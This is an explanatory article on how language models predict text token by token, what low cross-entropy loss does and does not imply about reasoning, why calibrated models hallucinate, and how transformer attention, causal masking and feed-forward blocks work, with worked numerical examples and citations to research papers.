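# Next-token prediction and transformer attention: what they do and do not imply about reasoning in language models

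## How a language model produces text one token at a time

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes the probability that each token in a fixed vocabulary comes next. A token is a word, part of a word or a symbol. To write a sentence, software picks one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the end of the text, and runs the network again on the longer text. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all write their answers this way. Developers first train the network on an enormous amount of existing text, solely to give high probability to the token that came next. This is why language models are often described as systems that "only predict the next token". Some people conclude from this description that the models cannot reason, while others argue that predicting text well enough requires reasoning.

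### From a prompt to a probability for every token

English grammar requires "are" or "were" rather than "is" after the prompt "The keys to the old cabinet", because the verb must agree with "keys", not the nearer noun "cabinet". A network that continues the sentence correctly has to carry information about "keys" across the four words in between.

A program called a tokenizer first splits the text into tokens and replaces each one with its number in the vocabulary. Common words usually have their own token, so this prompt is about six tokens long. Rarer words are split into several tokens, as when GPT-3's tokenizer splits "tokenizer" into "token" and "izer". One widespread method, byte-pair encoding, builds the vocabulary by starting with single characters and repeatedly merging the most frequent neighbouring pair until it reaches a preset size.

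The network then looks up a vector for each token, a list of often thousands of numbers that training has set. From here on it holds one vector per position and revises it layer by layer. The vector for one position at one layer is a hidden state. There are typically several dozen layers, and each does two jobs. Attention moves information between positions. A feed-forward block then processes each position separately, with the same weights everywhere. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write a layer as two additions (leaving out some rescaling), where h stands for the hidden states that enter it:

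h′ = h + Attention(h)

h″ = h′ + FeedForward(h′)

Attention and feed-forward blocks both add to the existing vector, so the final state at a position is its starting vector plus every layer's contributions. In the example, attention at the position of "cabinet" might bring over the information that the subject is plural, and a later feed-forward block might use that information to make plural verbs more likely. Real networks can divide the work less cleanly, but this description is roughly right.

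Attention lets the state at each position draw on earlier positions but not later ones, so the state at "keys" is the same whatever words follow it. The model predicts the next token from the state at the last position after the last layer, so anything in the prompt that affects the prediction must reach that position. From that state, the network computes a score z for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one, where the probability of token i is e^zᵢ divided by the sum of e^zⱼ over all tokens j. One run through the layers is called a forward pass.

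Software outside the network chooses each token. It can take the most probable token every time, or it can sample, which means drawing at random in proportion to the probabilities, so the same prompt can yield different texts on different runs. Before the softmax, the software divides every score by a setting called temperature. If "are" scores one unit higher than "were", it is about 2.7 times as probable at temperature 1 and about 7.4 times as probable at temperature 0.5. Lower temperatures therefore make the output more predictable and less varied.

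Suppose the draw gives "were". The text now has seven tokens, and the next forward pass yields probabilities for the eighth. The hidden states at the first six positions would be the same as before, so software usually stores what attention needs from them. The new position can use these stored results as well as the words themselves, so the model does not start entirely from scratch at each token. The loop runs until the draw gives a special end-of-text token or the text reaches a length limit.

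Training does not need this loop, because the whole text is already available. The machine-learning author Sebastian Raschka gives the example of a chunk of five tokens, which supplies four predictions and their correct answers when shifted by one place. The network can make all four predictions in a single forward pass, and nobody has to label the data. Each prediction starts from the true preceding text, a practice called teacher forcing. During generation, however, the text the model continues contains its own earlier tokens, including any mistakes.

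### Why any distribution over texts can take this form

Multiplying the probabilities of the successive tokens gives the probability of a whole text. For a text made of the tokens x₁ to xₙ, with the bar meaning "given":

p(x₁, …, xₙ) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · … · p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁) = ∏ₜ p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

This factorisation follows from the definition of conditional probability, so it assumes nothing about language. The probability of a token given the earlier ones is defined as p(x₁, …, xₜ) divided by p(x₁, …, xₜ₋₁). When every factor is written as such a fraction, each numerator cancels the denominator of the next, leaving only p(x₁, …, xₙ). If some opening has probability zero, the later factors are undefined, but the whole text has probability zero anyway. The end-of-text token allows the same factorisation to cover texts of different lengths.

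The identity covers every distribution over texts, so writing one token at a time rules out no kind of text, including texts whose authors did not think from left to right. A riddle writer, for example, starts from the answer and works back to the clues. Riddles still have a probability for the first token, a probability for the second given the first, and so on. A system with exactly those probabilities would produce clues that fit their answers as often as people's clues do.

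The chain rule expresses the probability of a text as a product of next-token probabilities, but it does not determine how much computation each one takes. Suppose every text in a collection gives a large number followed by its two prime factors. The probability of the first digit after the number is well defined, but a predictor has to factor the number to get it right, which is hard. If the texts instead give the prime factors first and then their product, the predictor only has to multiply. The chain rule holds for both collections, and whether a network with a fixed number of layers can compute the probabilities it needs is a separate question.

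### A short history

Researchers worked with these conditional probabilities long before neural networks could estimate them. In *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951), Claude Shannon had a person guess an unfamiliar passage one letter at a time, and gave the correct letter after each miss. The guesser got 89 of 129 letters and spaces right (69%), and most often made errors at the beginnings of words and syllables. Accuracy increased with context. The best first guess is right 18% of the time with no preceding letters and 29% with one, and Shannon's subject reached 80% with a hundred. Shannon estimated that ordinary literary English carries about one bit per letter, the information in a single yes-or-no answer, compared with 4.7 bits if all 26 letters were equally likely. He also tested guessing backwards. In theory the uncertainty is the same in both directions, and the scores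 were close (66 of 101 letters right on the first guess, compared with 70 forwards), although guessing backwards felt much harder.

For decades, computer models of language relied on counts of short word sequences, a method that works poorly for longer ones. In *A Neural Probabilistic Language Model* (2003), Bengio, Ducharme and colleagues pointed out that a full probability table for ten consecutive words from a vocabulary of 100,000 would have 10⁵⁰ − 1 free parameters, and that a new sentence is likely to differ from every sentence in the training data. Their neural network instead learned a vector for each word, so that a training sentence about one word could also inform predictions about similar words. In 2017, a group at Google introduced the transformer, a design with attention layers that nearly all large language models still build on. OpenAI then made transformers much larger. GPT-2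 had 1.5 billion weights in 2019, and GPT-3 had 175 billion in 2020. GPT-3 could often pick up a task from a few examples in its prompt.

### The stages of training

The original GPT-3 was a base model, a network trained only to predict the next token. Today's chatbots go through several further stages of training. Most companies don't publish the details, but the Allen Institute for AI has released the data, code and intermediate versions of its Olmo 3 models, and *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes each stage.

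| Stage | Material | What training pushes towards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pretraining | up to 5.9 trillion tokens, largely from web pages and academic PDFs | high probability for the next token |
| Midtraining | 100 billion tokens, chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and question answering | the same |
| Long-context extension | 50 or 100 billion tokens, including many long documents | the same |
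| Supervised fine-tuning | prompts with example responses | the same, on the responses |
| Preference tuning | pairs of a better and a worse response | higher probability for the better response relative to the worse |
| Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards | the model's own attempts at problems | attempts that pass an automatic check |

For the larger of the two Olmo 3 sizes, the first three stages took about 47 days and the rest about nine.

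Supervised fine-tuning changes the material and keeps the objective. *OLMo-Detect* (2026), a study of the preceding Olmo generation, defines it as training on pairs of prompts and responses with the ordinary next-token loss. The break comes afterwards. Preference tuning compares whole responses. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards uses a rule-based checker where earlier methods used a second network that had learned to score answers. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026), an account of the energy that went into Olmo 3, splits this last stage into two workloads: a generator writes out attempts, token by token, and a trainer updates the weights on the basis of those attempts. There is no existing text to match. What counts is whether the finished attempt passes. (The Olmo 3 team also applied reinforcement learning to general chat, where no simple check exists.)

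"It only predicts the next token" is a fair description of how a base model is trained. It is only partly accurate for a finished chatbot, or for a reasoning model that writes long chains of intermediate steps before its answer. Such a model still produces one token at a time from a list of probabilities, but those probabilities are no longer just estimates of how a web document would continue, because developers have shifted them towards responses that people prefer or that a checker accepts. Even a base model may be trained on more than ordinary web text. The Olmo 3 team, for example, deliberately included instructions and worked reasoning in the midtraining data.

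### Looking inside

Researchers know a language model's training objective and can read its output, but they can't readily see how it computes that output, because training sets the weights and nobody writes the procedure they carry out. Researchers have two main ways of studying this computation.

A probe is a simple classifier that tests whether certain information can be read from a model's hidden states. A researcher records the states for many inputs, labels each input (true or false, past or present tense), trains the classifier on some of the examples and tests it on the others. The classifier is kept simple because a powerful one may work out the property by itself. *Probing Classifiers* (2021), a review of the method, discusses this problem.

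In an intervention, a researcher changes hidden states during a run and records the effect on the output. One common form is activation patching, in which the researcher copies states from one run into another. If the output changes as predicted, the copied states carried information that the network uses.

A successful probe alone does not show this, because a network can hold information that plays no part in its output. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) demonstrated this in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*. They trained small networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only pairs in the past tense, so that tense could not help with the task. A probe could still recover tense from the vectors that these networks computed for new sentences. For one network, the probe was right 82.8% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and 82.9% when the network was trained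 on mixed tenses. Much of the information came from ready-made word vectors. When the networks started with random vectors instead, probe accuracy dropped to between 60% and 63%. These networks were older and much simpler than transformers, but the same logic applies to both.

Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, tested six base language models on statements that a city is not in a given country. Probes separated the true statements from the false ones without error in all six. Two of the models, OLMo 2 and Apertus 1.5, nevertheless answered "False" almost every time, and Apertus on the whole gave "True" a higher probability for false statements than for true ones. Supervised fine-tuning corrected the answers. Laubrock then copied hidden states from the fine-tuned version of each model into its base version, at the positions just after the statement and halfway up the layers. The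 base versions then judged the statements about as well as the fine-tuned ones, which showed that the copied states affected the answer, something the probes alone had not established.

Interventions can also fail to detect information that a network uses. Barez and colleagues note that when a researcher removes some information, a second copy or another route through the layers can make up for the loss, leaving the behaviour unchanged.

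An argument about reasoning in language models can start from the training objective and what a network must compute to predict text well. It can start from the architecture and what a fixed stack of layers can compute in one forward pass, or in many passes that use the text the model has already generated. Or it can start from the computation that a particular network has learned, as far as probes and interventions reveal it. What can we conclude about reasoning from each of these?

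## What low next-token loss requires a model to learn

Next-token training lowers a single number, the cross-entropy loss. At each position in a training text, take the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, take its logarithm, and change the sign. The loss is the average of these values:

L(q) = −(1/n) · E[ Σₜ ln q(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) ]

Here q is the model, p is the source of the training data, E is the average over texts from p, and n is the length of a text. With natural logarithms, the loss is measured in nats, each about 1.44 bits. If a text reads "The capital of France is Paris" and the model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.8, the loss on that token is 0.22 nats. Raising the probability to 0.9 cuts the loss to 0.11 nats. Confident mistakes produce much larger losses, such as 4.6 nats when the model gives the actual next token a probability of 0.01.

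No model can bring the average to zero, because text is partly unpredictable. Cao and Vempala (2025), in *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction*, split the loss over a whole text into two parts:

n · L(q) = H(p) + D(p‖q)

H(p) = −E[ln p(x)] is the entropy of the text, and D(p‖q) = E[ln p(x) − ln q(x)] is the divergence of the model from the text. Adding them cancels the ln p terms and leaves −E[ln q(x)], which the chain rule turns back into a sum over tokens. The entropy is the same for every model. The divergence is never negative and is zero only when the model's probabilities match the text's exactly.

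If "She ordered a cup of" continues with "tea" half the time and "coffee" half the time, the entropy of that next token is 0.69 nats. A model that assigns a probability of 0.8 to "tea" and 0.2 to "coffee" has an average loss of 0.92 nats. The difference of 0.22 nats is the divergence between the model's distribution and the true one, and it is the only part of the loss that training can remove.

The only thing about a model that affects its loss is the probabilities it outputs. Two networks that output the same probabilities have the same loss, even if they compute them in different ways. So an argument that low loss implies reasoning has to show that no other kind of computation would produce such good probabilities.

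### The detective-novel argument

Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, gave the best-known argument of this kind in March 2023. He was talking to Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, and *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever* (2023) is a transcript of the conversation. Take a detective novel with a complicated plot, many characters and scattered clues. On the last page the detective gathers everyone and announces the culprit's name. Sutskever's claim was that predicting that name better and better takes more and more understanding of the book. Spelled out, the argument needs four premises:

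1. Some tokens depend on facts that the earlier text implies without stating.
2. A model that gives those tokens higher probability has lower loss.
3. In a novel that is new to the model, only a computation that combines the clues can reliably give the right name a high probability.
4. If such a computation would lower the loss, training finds it.

The clues in a detective story imply who the culprit is, and assigning a higher probability to the correct name lowers the loss by definition. It is harder to show that a model must combine the clues to predict the name. The culprit is often a prominent character whom nobody has accused yet, and a model could learn that pattern without following the plot. For famous novels, the training data probably include summaries that reveal the ending. Shortcuts like these should beat guessing, but probably not by enough to name the culprit reliably in a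 well-made new book. Whether training finds the better method, combining the clues, is an empirical question that depends on what the network can compute and how training searches.

Sutskever spoke of understanding, and Huang added that naming the murderer takes "a fair amount of reasoning". Sutskever replied cautiously, saying that reasoning was not well defined, that it still lagged behind GPT-4's other capabilities, and that asking the network to think out loud helped a great deal. In a talk the next month, transcribed in Stanford eCorner's *Inside OpenAI* (2023), he called prediction "the way you operationalize understanding".

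If there are five suspects, a model that cannot tell them apart gives the culprit a probability of 0.2, while one that has solved the mystery might give 0.95. Solving it therefore lowers the loss on the culprit's name by ln(0.95/0.2), or 1.56 nats. A novel of this sort runs to perhaps 100,000 tokens, so the average loss falls by about 0.000016 nats per token. A slightly better grasp of punctuation that lowered the loss by 0.001 nats per token would lower the total by 100 nats over the same book, 64 times as much. One would therefore expect training to pick up frequent and simple regularities first.

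Learning should not stop with the easy tokens, however. Training adjusts the weights according to how a small change would affect the loss, and the derivative of the loss with respect to the correct token's score is q − 1, where q is the probability the model gives that token. The derivative has a magnitude of 0.01 for a token predicted at 0.99, and 0.8 for the culprit's name predicted at 0.2. As the model approaches certainty on the easy tokens, more of the useful gradient comes from the hard ones. Random tokens also contribute to the gradient, but in different directions in different texts, so their effects roughly cancel. Even if only one token in 100,000 required an inference like the detective's, the 5.9 trillion tokens of Olmo 3's pretraining would contain 59 million of them.

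A later version of the argument replaces the detective with a physicist. *Aren't AIs just predicting the next token?*, part of the online material for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book on AI risk, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes a transcript in which a professor answers a student's question. It argues that a model that can predict a novel answer the first time it appears must be able to reason about physics at least as well as the professor. This is hard to dispute if any computation that reliably gets such answers counts as reasoning. But a low average loss does not show that a model can predict them. On the detective novel, a model's loss could be within 0.00002 nats per token of the loss of a model that solves the case, even if it could only guess who did it.

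### Prediction as compression

Sutskever came to this view through data compression. Arithmetic coding uses a model's probabilities to store a text, using −log₂ q bits for a token of probability q. A token with probability 1/8 takes three bits, and a very likely one takes a small fraction of a bit. The receiver decodes the text by running the same model to get the same probabilities. Apart from a bit or two of rounding, the length of the file is the model's total loss on the text, measured in bits. Solving the mystery shortens the file by 2.25 bits, while the whole novel takes several hundred thousand bits by Shannon's estimate of one bit per letter.

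Delétang and colleagues at Google DeepMind applied this in *Language Modeling Is Compression* (2023). Chinchilla, a language model trained mostly on text, compressed image patches to 43.4% of their original size and speech recordings to 16.4%. The dedicated formats PNG and FLAC compressed the same data to 58.5% and 30.3%, respectively. These figures exclude the model's weights, which took up far more space than the data. In *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024), Yuzhen Huang and colleagues compared about 30 public models and found that average benchmark scores rose almost linearly with how well a model compressed text. This correlation fits Sutskever's view, but it doesn't show which regularities the better models had learned.

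Sutskever told Huang that to compress data really well, "you must extract all the hidden secrets which exist in it". His early evidence was a small network that OpenAI had trained to predict the next character of Amazon reviews. One of its units came to track whether the review was positive or negative. This improves predictions throughout the review because a reviewer's opinion affects word choice from start to finish, whereas learning a pattern that affects only one token per book would save just a few bits per book.

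Wang (2026), in *Learning Representations through Token Prediction*, proves something similar about word meaning under idealised conditions. If a model predicts accurately enough, its vectors for two tokens are close together when the tokens occur in similar contexts and far apart when they do not. The guarantee holds up to an error of √(ε/p), where ε is the model's average prediction error and p is the frequency of the rarer token. As with the culprit's name, a low average error therefore constrains rare cases only weakly. If the rarer token makes up one in 10,000 tokens, an average prediction error of 0.0001 gives √(ε/p) = 1, which makes the guarantee empty because the distances between contexts that it concerns never exceed 1.

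### A theorem about longer passages

Correct reasoning usually takes many tokens, and a model that is nearly right about each one might still write passages that make no sense. Cao and Vempala ask how well a model with low next-token loss must predict the next k tokens.

A distinguisher is a test that takes the opening of a real text and k tokens that follow it, either the real ones or the model's, and returns 1 or 0. Its advantage is how much more often it returns 1 for the model's continuations than for the real ones, averaged over all positions in the text. For example, a grammar check is good at detecting text from a trigram model, which predicts each word from the two before it. Any three words in a row look fine, but longer stretches are often ungrammatical.

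A successful distinguisher would make a lower loss possible. For example, if a grammar check flags 12% of a model's ten-token continuations and 2% of real ones, its advantage α is 0.1. A second model can multiply the probability of every flagged continuation by e^−α, about 0.905, and then rescale all the probabilities to sum to one. Since the check seldom flags real text, real text on average gains more from the rescaling than it loses from the multiplication. Cao and Vempala prove that the loss falls by at least α²/(4k) per token, which is 0.00025 nats here, with k = 10. The new model can still write one token at a time, computing each next-token probability by summing over every way of finishing the ten-token block.

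A slightly larger network can contain both the old model and the distinguisher, and so carry out this correction. If the best network of a given size had a distinguisher with an advantage above ε, the best network of the next size up would therefore have a loss at least ε²/(4k) lower. A uniform guess over a vocabulary of V tokens has a loss of ln V, and no loss is below zero, so at most 4k · ln V/ε² such drops are possible. At every other size, the best network has no such distinguisher. Nobody has to identify a distinguisher, because minimising the loss deals with all of them at once.

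The theorem takes a fixed window k, a tolerance ε, and limits on the size d and running time τ of the distinguishers. We choose a network size at random from a suitable range and minimise the loss at that size and the next. With probability at least 0.9, this yields a model whose output no distinguisher within those limits can distinguish from real text with an advantage above ε. The model's size grows in proportion to k²(d + k)/ε⁴ and does not depend on document length.

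Cao and Vempala apply this to training texts that consist of multi-step arithmetic, algebra or logical deductions. If a small network can check whether a derivation is correct, a model with minimal loss has to write correct derivations of up to k tokens, apart from errors within the tolerance. Low loss does not determine how the model produces these derivations.

The guarantee covers only recurrent networks, an older design that reads one token at a time and carries a limited memory forward. Kong, Dexheimer and Schmidt-Hieber (2026), in *Generalization Bounds for Transformer-Based Next-Token Prediction in a Language Model*, bound the prediction error of transformers that minimise cross-entropy. However, they assume that each next-token probability combines a universal language rule with a context function for the document, and that both depend on only a fixed number of previous tokens. They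 present this model as a starting point for analysis, not as a realistic account of how text is produced.

Cao and Vempala also assume that training reaches the lowest loss possible at a given size. Real training uses gradient descent, which reduces the loss in small steps and is not guaranteed to reach that minimum. Because the advantage is an average over texts like the training data, the theorem does not cover unfamiliar problems, or even rare tokens in familiar ones. With a ten-token window, a test of the culprit's name can affect the result at only about ten positions in the novel. Its advantage is below 0.0001, so a model that meets a tolerance of 0.01 may still get the name wrong. Each comparison also starts from a real opening, so it can miss errors that build up over long stretches of the model's own writing, a common worry about teacher forcing.

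### When predicting is harder than writing

The networks in the theorem may also take very long to run, because each correction sums over all k-token continuations. The bound on running time is τ · (k2ᵏ)^O(k/ε²). For k = 10 and ε = 0.1, with the unknown constant set to 1, the factor multiplying τ has about 4,000 digits. This is an upper limit, and most text presumably requires far less time, though for some texts there may be no faster method.

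Cao and Vempala consider texts that give a number before its prime factors, with the prompt "The prime factors of 49990139543 are". A program that composes whole texts can choose the primes first and multiply them, so it runs fast and matches the distribution exactly. A next-token predictor is given the number first, so it has to factor it to predict the primes.

Cryptographers commonly assume, without proof, that no efficient classical algorithm can factor the product of two large random primes, except in rare cases. If they are right, then for large enough numbers, the output of every efficient next-token model differs from this distribution by a statistical distance of at least 0.99, where 1 would mean no overlap. The chain rule guarantees that the correct next-token probabilities exist, but no efficient model can compute them. A very simple distinguisher could detect the failure, because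 checking an answer takes only one multiplication. The theorem still holds because its networks can take exponential time.

Ordinary writing can have the same asymmetry. AGI Friday's *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* borrows an example from Yudkowsky and Soares, in which doctors write case histories of a new disease they do not understand. The doctors record that a patient came in with a cough and later ran a fever, but a model needs something closer to a theory of the disease to predict the fever. The objective can therefore reward abilities that the writers of the text lacked, a point that comes up again in the debate over "predictors, not imitators".

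Rewarding an ability does not guarantee that the network acquires it. A network that cannot work out the answer gets its lowest loss by spreading probability over the plausible answers. Sampling from that distribution then produces one specific answer, which is probably wrong.

### Low loss does not make a model truthful

People write many false things, and a model that matches their text will assign those falsehoods the same probability they have in the text. Sutskever told Huang that a model needs additional training to become a truthful assistant.

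Kalai and Vempala (2023) show in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* that language models would hallucinate, or produce plausible falsehoods, even if every training text were true. Their example is a post about a woman who had a tuna sandwich at a certain restaurant last Tuesday. People often write such posts, so a good predictor should give them a fair amount of probability, but any that a model makes up will almost certainly be false.

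The proof uses an old statistical estimate that goes back to Alan Turing: the share of facts that occur exactly once in a sample is roughly the chance that the next fact will be new. Suppose half the lunch posts in the training data report something that no other post reports. About half of future lunch posts will then report something new as well. A calibrated model, one whose probabilities match how often things really turn up, must give about half its probability to lunches it has never read about. It cannot tell which of them happened, and the false ones vastly outnumber the true ones, so nearly all of that half goes to falsehoods. In the simplest version of the result, with probability at least 99% over training sets of n documents:

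hallucination rate ≥ share of facts seen once − miscalibration − 300 · (facts / possible falsehoods) − 7/√n

Kalai and Vempala find no such pressure towards error on facts that recur in the training data, or on facts that follow from rules, such as 572 < 120,523. They would expect even an ideal, "super-intelligent" model to hallucinate if its goal were to predict accurately. Inventing what someone ate for lunch is therefore weak evidence that a model cannot reason, but a mistake in arithmetic needs another explanation.

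Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extend the result to models that answer prompts and can say "I don't know". They turn a model into a classifier that accepts a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above a threshold. If this classifier cannot separate true statements from false ones, the model must also generate false ones, at roughly twice the classifier's error rate or more. For example, if 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, a base model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. They also expect the model to be calibrated. If it gave too much or too little probability to the statements above the threshold as a group, rescaling would lower the cross-entropy loss, so training tends to remove the mismatch. The same problem affects any method that fits the distribution of text this closely, whether or not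 it writes one token at a time.

Neither result makes hallucination inevitable in a finished chatbot. A program that used a database and a calculator and answered "I don't know" to everything else would never hallucinate, although it would predict text terribly. Later training can move a model in that direction, with some loss of calibration. Kalai and colleagues attribute much of the remaining error to how developers grade models. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine give no credit for "I don't know", so guessing can only help a model's score. They propose stating a penalty for wrong answers in the question. If a wrong answer loses nine points and a right one gains one, guessing raises the expected score only when the model is more than 90% confident. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) identifies other causes after pretraining, including reward models that favour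 answers which merely sound plausible.

The bound is also a rough guide to real error rates. Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tried to turn it into an exact formula, but the coefficients varied widely with the model and the data. They relied instead on the qualitative relationship among facts seen once, miscalibration and hallucination.

Kalai and Vempala assume that all unseen statements are, on average, equally likely to be true. Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) point out in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* that this assumption leaves practically no room for any learning method to make discoveries. In science, existing knowledge makes some untested claims much more plausible than others. If the new claims that a model favours have an average probability γ of being true, it should produce γ/(1 − γ)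 discoveries for every hallucination, which is one at γ = 0.5 and nine at γ = 0.9. Uzunoglu and colleagues trained models to propose chemical formulas and changes to DNA sequences, and tested them on results published after the models' knowledge cutoffs. Training sets with more facts seen only once, the same facts that drive hallucination in Kalai and Vempala's theory, consistently led to more discoveries.

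## How attention selects relevant context

Low loss constrains a model's probabilities but not how the model computes them. In a transformer, only attention moves information between positions. For example, the prompt "The trophy did not fit in the suitcase because it was too big. What was too big? The" should be followed by "trophy". If "small" replaces "big" in both places, the next word should be "suitcase". Both prompts end in the token "The", so the model can get both right only if attention brings information from earlier positions to the last one.

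### Queries, keys and values

An attention head is a unit that copies information from earlier positions to the current one, weighted by relevance. It starts by multiplying the hidden state h at each position by three matrices of learned weights, which gives three shorter vectors:

q = h·Wq (the query), k = h·Wk (the key), v = h·Wv (the value)

Loosely, the query describes what information would be useful at a position, the key describes what information a position can provide, and the value is the information that the head copies. Nobody assigns these meanings to the numbers. Training adjusts the matrices that produce the vectors, and the three vectors differ because the head uses them differently.

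The head compares the current position with an earlier one by taking the dot product of the current query and the earlier key, which means multiplying the two vectors component by component and adding up the results. In a small example with invented numbers and only three earlier tokens, the query at the final "The" is (2, 1, 0, 1).

| Token | Key | Dot product with the query | Divided by √4 | Weight |
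| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| trophy | (2, 1, 1, 1) | 6 | 3 | 0.71 |
| suitcase | (1, 1, 2, 1) | 4 | 2 | 0.26 |
| because | (0, 1, 3, −1) | 0 | 0 | 0.04 |

The vectors have four components, so the head divides each dot product by √4 = 2. Softmax, which also produces the next-token probabilities, turns the results into weights. It computes e³ ≈ 20.1, e² ≈ 7.4 and e⁰ = 1, and divides each by their sum, 28.5, so the weights add up to one, apart from rounding.

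Finally, the head multiplies each value vector by its weight and adds the results. If the values are (10, 0) for "trophy", (0, 10) for "suitcase" and (0, 0) for "because", the sum is (7.1, 2.6), which is mostly information from "trophy". A fourth matrix converts this sum to a vector the same length as a hidden state, and the network adds that vector to the hidden state at the last position.

For all positions at once, the calculation is

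Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V

The rows of Q, K and V are the queries, keys and values, with one row per position. Row i, column j of QKᵀ holds the score between query i and key j, which is their dot product. Softmax turns each row of scores into weights, and multiplying by V gives the weighted sums of the values. *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention* (Chedid, 2026) explains that dividing the scores by √d, where d is the length of a query or key, keeps them on a consistent scale as d changes.

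Dividing by √d keeps the typical size of the scores from growing with d. If the components of a query and a key are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance d and so a standard deviation of √d. At d = 128, a common size, that is about 11. Two scores 11 apart give weights that differ by a factor of about 60,000, so without the division a single token would often get nearly all the weight before training. The head would also be hard to train, because the derivative of a weight a with respect to its own score is a(1 − a), which is close to zero when a is close to 0 or 1. In the trophy example, leaving out the division would raise the first weight from 0.71 to 0.88.

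The formula selects "trophy" only because the query already matches its key. For the model to get the "small" version right, the query at the same final "The" has to match the key of "suitcase" better. Earlier layers must therefore have computed, at least in part, that an object too big to fit is the one that goes inside. A single attention step retrieves an answer that the vectors already make easy to find, so any reasoning in the answer depends on how the network built those vectors over many layers.

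### Later words cannot change earlier states

In the first sentence, "it" comes before "big". A reader who reaches "big" can go back and decide what "it" meant, but the network can't revise its state at "it", which is the same whether the sentence ends in "big" or "small". That state can represent both candidates or favor the more likely one, but the network has to resolve the reference at a later position, such as "big" itself, the question mark or the final "The". At those positions, attention can combine information from "trophy", "suitcase" and "fit".

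The causal mask prevents each position from attending to later ones. Before the softmax, the network replaces every score between a query and a later key with minus infinity. Since e to the power of minus infinity is zero, later positions get no weight. The mask is necessary because, in training, the model makes all its predictions for a text in a single forward pass. Without it, the model could predict the word after "too" by copying "big" from the next position, and wouldn't have to learn to predict it from the preceding words.

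The mask also lets software store the keys and values from earlier positions during generation (the "KV cache"). For each new token, the network computes one query, key and value per head and compares the query with the stored keys. The largest GPT-3 has 96 layers with 96 heads each, and its keys and values have 128 components, so each token adds about 2.4 million numbers to the cache. At two bytes per number, the cache for a 100,000-token text would take about 470 gigabytes in a model of that design. To save memory, many newer models let several heads share one set of keys and values. In the 70-billion-weight version of Llama 3, for example, 64 query heads share eight sets.

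### Many heads, word order and the feed-forward blocks

A single head produces one weighted average per position. If processing a verb requires information about both its subject and the tense of an earlier clause, one head would have to blend the two. A layer therefore runs many heads in parallel, each with its own matrices, and adds their outputs to the hidden state. In trained models, some heads mostly attend to the previous token, and others find earlier occurrences of the current token, which is a basis for learning from a prompt.

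Nothing in the attention formula depends on word order. "Did the dog bite the man?" and "Did the man bite the dog?" contain the same tokens, and without information about position, a first-layer head at the question mark would produce the same output for both. (Later layers could recover some of the order, because the mask lets each position draw on a different set of tokens.) The original transformer added a vector for each position to the token's vector. Many current models instead rotate queries and keys by an angle proportional to their position. For a pair of components, with the query at position m and the key at position j, the dot product becomes

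|q| · |k| · cos(φ + (m − j)θ)

where φ is the angle between the two before rotation and θ is a fixed step. The score then depends on the distance m − j and not on where in the text the pair occurs. Different pairs of components use different steps, so a head can respond to both short and long distances.

Once the attention weights are fixed, a head can only compute a weighted sum of values, each a linear function of one hidden state. The feed-forward block can respond to combinations of features, which this sum cannot. It multiplies the state at one position by a matrix, usually producing a vector several times as long, applies a nonlinear function such as setting negative numbers to zero, and multiplies by a second matrix to return to the original length. For example, if attention has brought information about "Eiffel" to the position of "Tower", a component that becomes positive only when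 both are present can add information about Paris. In the classic design, feed-forward blocks hold about two thirds of each layer's parameters.

### What attention weights do not show

A weight of 0.71 on "trophy" doesn't establish that the word is the reason for the answer. Software can display the weights for any sentence, and in the late 2010s researchers often presented them as explanations. But a position contributes its weight times its value, so a position with a large weight and a value near zero contributes almost nothing. After the first few layers, the state at "trophy" also contains information from the words before it, so a head that attends to that position may be copying something else. Later layers can also cancel a head's output or make no use of it.

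In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) argued against using attention weights to explain a model's predictions. They trained recurrent networks with an attention layer on tasks such as classifying reviews and answering questions. The weights often correlated poorly with other measures of a word's importance, such as how much the output changes when the word is removed. For many inputs, Jain and Wallace also found a very different set of weights that left the prediction almost the same.

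Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* that Jain and Wallace had picked the alternative weights separately for each input while holding the rest of the network fixed, so there was no reason to think that any trained model would produce them. Wiegreffe and Pinter instead trained whole models to match the original predictions with different attention weights, and found this harder on some datasets than on others. They also replaced the learned weights with equal ones. This made little difference on some tasks, so the learned weights mattered little there and those tasks could not show whether attention explains a model's predictions. They also argued that a second possible explanation does not make the first one wrong, unless an explanation has to be unique.

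The reply shows that learned attention weights can carry real information about a model, but not that they fully explain a prediction. These networks had one attention layer, while a large language model has thousands of heads across dozens of layers, so there is more reason to be cautious about treating its attention weights as explanations. Intervening on a head's output is a better test of what the head does.

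A large attention weight may also have little to do with the particular text. Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026), in *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, measured how much each head attends, on average over many texts, from one kind of token to another. They then replaced the heads' attention with these averages in Pythia, a family of models with saved versions from throughout training. Early in training, the replacement left the loss on real text unchanged at all three sizes tested, up to 12 billion parameters. The losses with and without the replacement diverged later, around the time heads that copy from the prompt appear. So a head can have uneven, sensible-looking weights and still do nothing specific to the text. In trained models, Adler and colleagues use the gap between a head's output and its average to find heads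 that depend on context. The gap can come from unusual weights, or from ordinary weights on values that already contain information from the context, and a plot of the weights would not show the second kind.

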